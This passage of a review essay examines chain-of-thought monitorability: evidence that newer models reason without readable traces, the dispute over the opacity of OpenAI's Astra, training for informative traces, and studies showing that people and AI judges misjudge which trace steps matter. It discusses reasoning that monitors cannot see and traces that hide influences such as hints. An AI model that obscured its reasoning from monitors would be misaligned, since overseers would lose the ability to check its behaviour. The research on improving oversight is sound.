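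The results weaken nostalgebraist's argument that on a hard enough problem, a model's partial results have to pass through readable text. The claim is still true, but it no longer covers many problems that people find difficult. For those problems, a trace may either record the reasoning or explain an answer the model could have given without it. A model that can answer without a trace doesn't necessarily ignore the trace when it writes one, as the maze experiments also illustrated. Finding out whether it does would take a separate test.

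### Why newer models need to write less

OpenAI published a study of the causes on 10 November 2026. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a trace when their base model has a lower perplexity. The base model is the network after pretraining, when it has learned only to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

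perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

This finding is inconvenient because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence and argues that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without a trace. If so, models may write down less of their reasoning as they get better at predicting text, even if developers don't intend it. Pachocki and colleagues call the ability to reason without a trace an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model, which is fair, since a model may still write useful traces that it doesn't need.

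They also found that some changes to a network's architecture improve its reasoning when it writes no trace. This bears on a dispute that began when Astra came out. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had improved Astra with a new technique that may also have made its reasoning less transparent. According to draganover, the reported technique is a looped transformer. This kind of network passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can perform more steps in sequence before it writes a token. OpenAI disputes the report. It accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but says this was not intentional.

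Both sides therefore agree that Astra writes less but disagree about why. OpenAI's November results don't settle the matter, because OpenAI identifies better pretraining and some architectural changes as causes. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that AISI's review, which OpenAI included in Astra's model card, also found Astra more opaque than its predecessors. But a review of the model's behaviour can't show whether anyone designed it that way.

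The dispute is awkward for OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who is among the people behind both the November study and an earlier warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). That paper called readable traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety and, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. Pachocki has since warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The November study is at least the kind of report that the 2025 paper requested.

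### Training traces to be informative

One response is to train models to put more into their traces. Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and two colleagues proposed this in an October 2026 paper, which Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, summarize. After the usual training, they reward the model for traces that are informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

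I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

Here H is uncertainty in bits. If a model answers the cancer question with "fish" half the time and "obesity" the other half, its answer has one bit of uncertainty. Its traces carry one bit of information if they always make clear which answer is coming, and none if they read the same before either answer. This measure uses the model's own output as the standard, so nobody has to label traces as good or bad.

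Bakker and Anwar report improvements in three models whose traces other training had made less useful, for example by compressing them. In models with ordinary traces, the method also made the trace more relevant to the final answer. But a trace can be informative about the answer without explaining it. The trace "I will answer fish" would score well because it fully identifies the answer, yet it explains nothing. A long argument for fish that omits the professor's hint would also score well. The reward can discourage traces that are unrelated to the answer, but it doesn't directly reward the model for disclosing what caused the argument.

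### Translating internal activity into text

The other response is to set aside the model's own account and translate its internal activity into words. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing ways to move beyond monitoring written traces. The search that Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran without a known solution does a simple version of this translation by turning internal states into arithmetic steps. A more general tool would describe a model's activity in ordinary sentences.

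Such a tool would be much easier to use than an attribution graph for finding out how a model added 36 and 59. A good translation might mention a sum of about 92 and a last digit of 5. But a tool that has learned from human writing could instead describe carrying the one, and a reader would probably find that more convincing. Researchers can tell which description is accurate only by experiment, for instance by changing the activity that the text describes and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

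## How well people and AI judges understand traces

A valid, faithful trace can still explain nothing to a reader who misunderstands it. Researchers have asked people how well they understand traces, and have checked whether what people or AI judges believe about a trace is true of the model.

### Traces that train models and traces that people like

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, used questions about overlapping events in people's lives. In one of them, the prompt lists a woman's jobs with their dates and asks which employer she worked for while she was at TDC, from 2004 to 2006. Two employers qualify, Tryg and Alka, both from 2002 to 2011. The researchers compared four kinds of trace:

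- The raw trace by DeepSeek-R1 goes through nine employers one at a time, then wonders whether to name both matches when the question says "employer".
- A summary of R1's trace, in under 100 words, by the smaller model GPT-4o-mini.
- An explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards from R1's trace and answer.
- A verified trace, which a program assembled. It names the time relation ("during") and quotes the facts about Tryg and Alka.

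The verified trace is the closest of these to symbolic grounding because its relation is one of four fixed categories, and a program can check both the category and the facts.

Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each kind of trace together with the correct answers. The raw traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the verified traces were among the worst. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a longer paper by the same researchers, shows that verified traces could be worse than none. Qwen3-1.7B answered 60.3% of the test questions correctly after training on answers alone, but 52.9% after training on verified traces. It scored 63.9% after training on traces with deliberately wrong relations and facts, a result similar to the one for swapped traces in mazes. On questions from a search engine, however,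 the same model scored 26.3% with verified traces, 20.3% with wrong ones and 3.4% with answers alone.

The result on dates may be poor because the verified trace doesn't let the model reason in steps. The model has to name the relation and then copy the right facts, so it must largely solve the question before it writes anything useful. R1's trace, by contrast, compares the dates as it goes. The model trained on verified traces also often wrote incorrect ones, naming the right relation in only 47% of the test questions and the right facts in 79%.

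The researchers then recruited 100 people and showed each of them five questions with answers and traces. Each person saw only one kind of trace, so 25 people rated each kind on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement or question | Raw R1 | Summary | Explanation | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
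| It helped me understand why the model concluded this | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People found the raw traces hardest to understand and the verified traces easiest, but symbolic form probably accounts for only a small part of the difference. Summarizing R1's trace raised the rating for following each step from 3.46 to 4.54, and the verified trace scored only 0.3 higher than the summary. Readers mostly seem to have liked short, focused traces.

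The workload figures call for some caution because they are hard to reconcile with the researchers' own significance tests. Mental demand averaged 4.65 for raw traces and 2.87 for summaries, yet the difference was not statistically significant in those tests.

The rating of 4.86 for understanding why the model reached its conclusion is the most misleading number in the table. The participants had no information about what the model did, so they could only judge how convincing the trace was, as Jacovi and Goldberg would have predicted. Even the two statements under the questionnaire's "faithfulness" heading were about gaps and agreement with the supplied facts.

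Even the rating for gaps is too favorable, because the verified trace about TDC doesn't compare any dates or rule out the other employers. A reader can easily do both, which is probably why few people minded. Doctors had a harder time supplying the medical reasons missing from MYCIN's rules.

### Which sentence led to this one?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave people a test with right and wrong answers. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote traces for 15 grade-school word problems. Participants saw the start of a trace, with one sentence marked as the target and four earlier sentences marked as options. They had to pick the option whose removal would make the model write a different target sentence.

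To find the true answer, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others and let the model write the target sentence again. Sentence c influences target sentence t if

M(question, sentences 1 to t − 1) ≠ M(question, the same sentences without c)

where M is the model's next sentence and ≠ means that the two versions differ in meaning. The model always chose its most probable token, so random variation could not cause a difference. Another language model compared the two versions and scored their similarity up to 10. A score of 2 or less counted as a change and a score of 8 or more as no change, and the researchers left out everything in between.

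In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

- A: the model says "Okay" and notes that James is doing sprints.
- B: it restates the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres.
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: it says that it will first understand the components.

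The answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice. Without C, the model starts a different sentence about what it should find first. Participants even saw the beginning of that sentence as a hint.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions each. On average they got 29.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. A background in science or engineering, experience with AI, and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, and that answer was right about 40% of the time.

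The average combines two very different scores. People got 37.8% right on R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that readers were looking for the wrong kind of sentence in Qwen's traces, rather than just being confused by them.

The questions that most people got wrong suggest that they were looking for a sentence that gave a good reason for the target sentence. In one, the model works out that if Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times 20. Most people chose the earlier sentence that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the correct option was the sentence that Seattle has 20 sheep. The sentence they chose does support the target, but the model repeated the same fact just before the target, and the fact was also in the original problem, so deleting one copy changed nothing.

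The test therefore doesn't quite measure whether people understand the reasoning. When the same fact appears in two places, deleting either copy may have no effect, even if the model uses the fact. A deletion that changes the next sentence also may not change the answer. If the model had started with a different sentence about James, it would very probably still have reached 540 metres, since both models solved all 15 problems. So a reader who ignores "let me break this down" may be right about what matters for the total, even if they are wrong about the next sentence.

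Still, the result suggests that people will struggle to follow a model's process by reading its trace. Levy and colleagues treat finding these influences as necessary for understanding the process, and their participants mostly couldn't find them, even on problems they could easily have solved themselves.

### The trace as stored state

In a later paper, *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues propose an account of traces that would explain such failures. A language model carries only the text from one token to the next. It may store some earlier calculations to save time, but it could recompute them all from the text. The trace is thus the state of the computation, the stored information from which the next step starts. A state has to contain what the next step needs but, unlike a log such as MYCIN's record of rules, it doesn't have to describe how the previous steps worked.

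Take their example of the Catalan numbers again. After 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, a program can get to 42 by multiplying the earlier numbers in pairs from opposite ends of the list:

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

The first method calculates 42 from all five numbers, but mathematicians also know a shortcut that uses only the last number and its position in the list. Here it gives 14 × 18 / 6 = 42. Programs using either method write the same list, and a checker would accept every entry. Nobody could tell from the list which method a program used.

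Levy and colleagues call it a misconception that such a list is complete. A program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second, leaving out whole steps. The model may also use words to encode something other than their ordinary meaning, as in the list with 10 added to every number.

This framework is useful for explaining how a trace can help a model without telling a reader much. It shows that a trace could have a private meaning, but it isn't an experiment, so it doesn't show that the traces of real models do. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on so much human writing may tend to use words in their ordinary sense. Their unqualified claim that traces are not faithful explanations also goes further than the evidence, since in some of the hint experiments the written argument did help cause the answer.

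They point out that even a developer who wanted faithful traces would face a conflict, because the same tokens would have to carry the computation forward and describe it to a reader, and what is best for one purpose may be bad for the other. The traces about job dates may be an example. R1's long comparison of employers was more useful for training models than the verified trace, but more tiring for people to read.

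### Measuring the importance of a step

Deleting a sentence shows whether it affects the next one. Du and colleagues wanted to know whether a step affects where the whole trace ends up. They define its importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance of success if the model continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the chance if it continues after a. Success can mean reaching the correct answer, but in most of the experiments it means reaching the original trace's answer, right or wrong, because the aim is to explain what the model did.

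Nobody can calculate these chances directly, so the researchers had the model finish the problem 50 times from each point and counted the correct answers. Here is an example with invented counts, using the triangle with legs of 5 and 12. Before the model works out the third side, 20 of 50 continuations reach the correct answer, 30. After it writes "the third side is 13", 45 of 50 do, so that step's advantage is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. If the next step is "now I add the three sides" and 46 of 50 continuations then succeed, its advantage is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02.

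With 50 continuations at each point, a single comparison can reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more when the chances are near one half, so a difference of 0.02 is within the noise. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighbouring steps where the chance seemed to stay level, and looked for jumps between these stretches. They called a step consequential if the jump was at least 95% likely to be larger than 0.1.

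Only about 2% of steps were consequential in the traces that Qwen3-1.7B generated for competition and school mathematics problems with its "thinking" mode off.

A step can be necessary even if its advantage is low. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Each partial result is necessary but has an advantage of zero, because the model would have found it anyway. The 13 in the triangle problem would also have zero advantage for any model that never gets Pythagoras wrong. Advantage identifies the points where the outcome was still uncertain, which is narrower than what most people mean by an important step.

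Du and colleagues found that with thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Every sampled continuation included a trace, so a high chance of success at the start shows that the model will reliably solve the problem by writing steps. It does not show that the model has already solved it, though the paper concludes that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins".

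The measure also shows an effect of hints that counting how often traces mention them would miss. The researchers used 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and readers strongly agreed that they had. Without a hint, 58% of the model's traces had at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, only 15% did. So in most traces with the hint, no step changed the likely verdict much, not even a step that mentioned the expert.

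### What AI judges can recover from the text

Du and colleagues then tested whether four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters, acting as judges, could find the consequential steps by reading the trace. Each judge received the problem, the correct answer, the whole trace and one step, and estimated that step's advantage on a scale from −1 to 1.

The researchers ranked the steps by these ratings and scored the ranking with PR-AUC, which is roughly the average share of consequential steps found while reading down the list. A random order scores about 0.02 here, because that is the proportion of steps that are consequential. Even a perfect judge could reach only about 0.6, because the true labels come from a limited number of samples. The best judge scored 0.065, about three times the random score and a ninth of the highest possible score.

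The same four models improved, though unevenly, after the researchers trained them on steps whose importance had been measured. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, about half of the possible score, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a correct one. Among the top 0.5% of steps in each ranking, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in traces with correct answers.

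The judges may have succeeded with wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those traces is often the one that announces the final answer, which is easy to recognize. The steps that rescued a correct answer are more interesting, but the judges found little in the text to help identify them.

The untrained judges improved with size, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model for its time, had trouble identifying which steps mattered. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) asked it to separate important steps, which the reasoning model needed to reach the correct answer, from removable ones. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Probes of the reasoning model's internal activity at the same steps reached 80% or more.

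The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers had used signals from inside the model to decide which steps were important, though they also ran a control with other labels. But the judge also did badly on a simpler test. The researchers used its rankings to shorten traces, removing the least important steps first as long as the model could still reach the answer. In all ten comparisons, following the judge's rankings left longer traces than removing steps in random order.

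Judges also overlook missing steps. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) found that three leading models rated traces as highly complete even when much of the intermediate reasoning was missing. People similarly saw few gaps in the verified traces about job dates.

### Checked steps and important steps

Symbolic traces should make it easier to tell which steps a conclusion depends on, because a machine can work this out by following the rules of the notation. The dependency graph of an arithmetic problem contains this information. If you delete any line of the program for Claire's omelets and run it again, the interpreter stops because a value is missing, so every line is necessary. The test works even if a comment repeats the deleted fact.

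But a line that the program needs did not always decide the outcome. Claire's question asked for dozens of eggs, and the model had failed to convert to dozens when it wrote an ordinary chain of thought. As an invented example, suppose that 25 of 50 programs for this question make the conversion and reach 7, but that 48 of 50 do once the model has written `dozen = 12` as its first line, because a model that has defined a dozen will probably use it. That line then has an advantage of 0.46, while the multiplications that follow have almost none, even though the program needs them.

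Most readers would take `dozen = 12` for a trivial definition and assume the multiplications were the hard part. They could check all six lines, find them correct, and still misjudge which line put the answer in doubt. Running the trace would not show them this, because an interpreter runs every line in the same way. The misjudgment doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how many eggs Claire eats, but it would lead an engineer who wants the model to stop forgetting units to work on the wrong line.

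This example extrapolates from these studies, none of which tested how people read programs, logical formulas or formal proofs. Even the verified traces that Bhambri and colleagues used were English sentences. Their participants were members of the public. Levy and colleagues' participants had degrees but read school arithmetic, not traces from their own field. Du and colleagues tested no human readers.

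Experts might well do better. A mathematician who reads a Lean proof can often recognize the lemma most important to the theorem from experience with similar proofs. But the model may have found that lemma at once and then struggled with a routine calculation. Researchers could test whether experts can distinguish the steps that matter to the theorem from those that affected the model's progress. They could sample many continuations of a formal proof, as Du and colleagues did for ordinary traces, and ask mathematicians to mark the lines where the model's chance of finishing changed.
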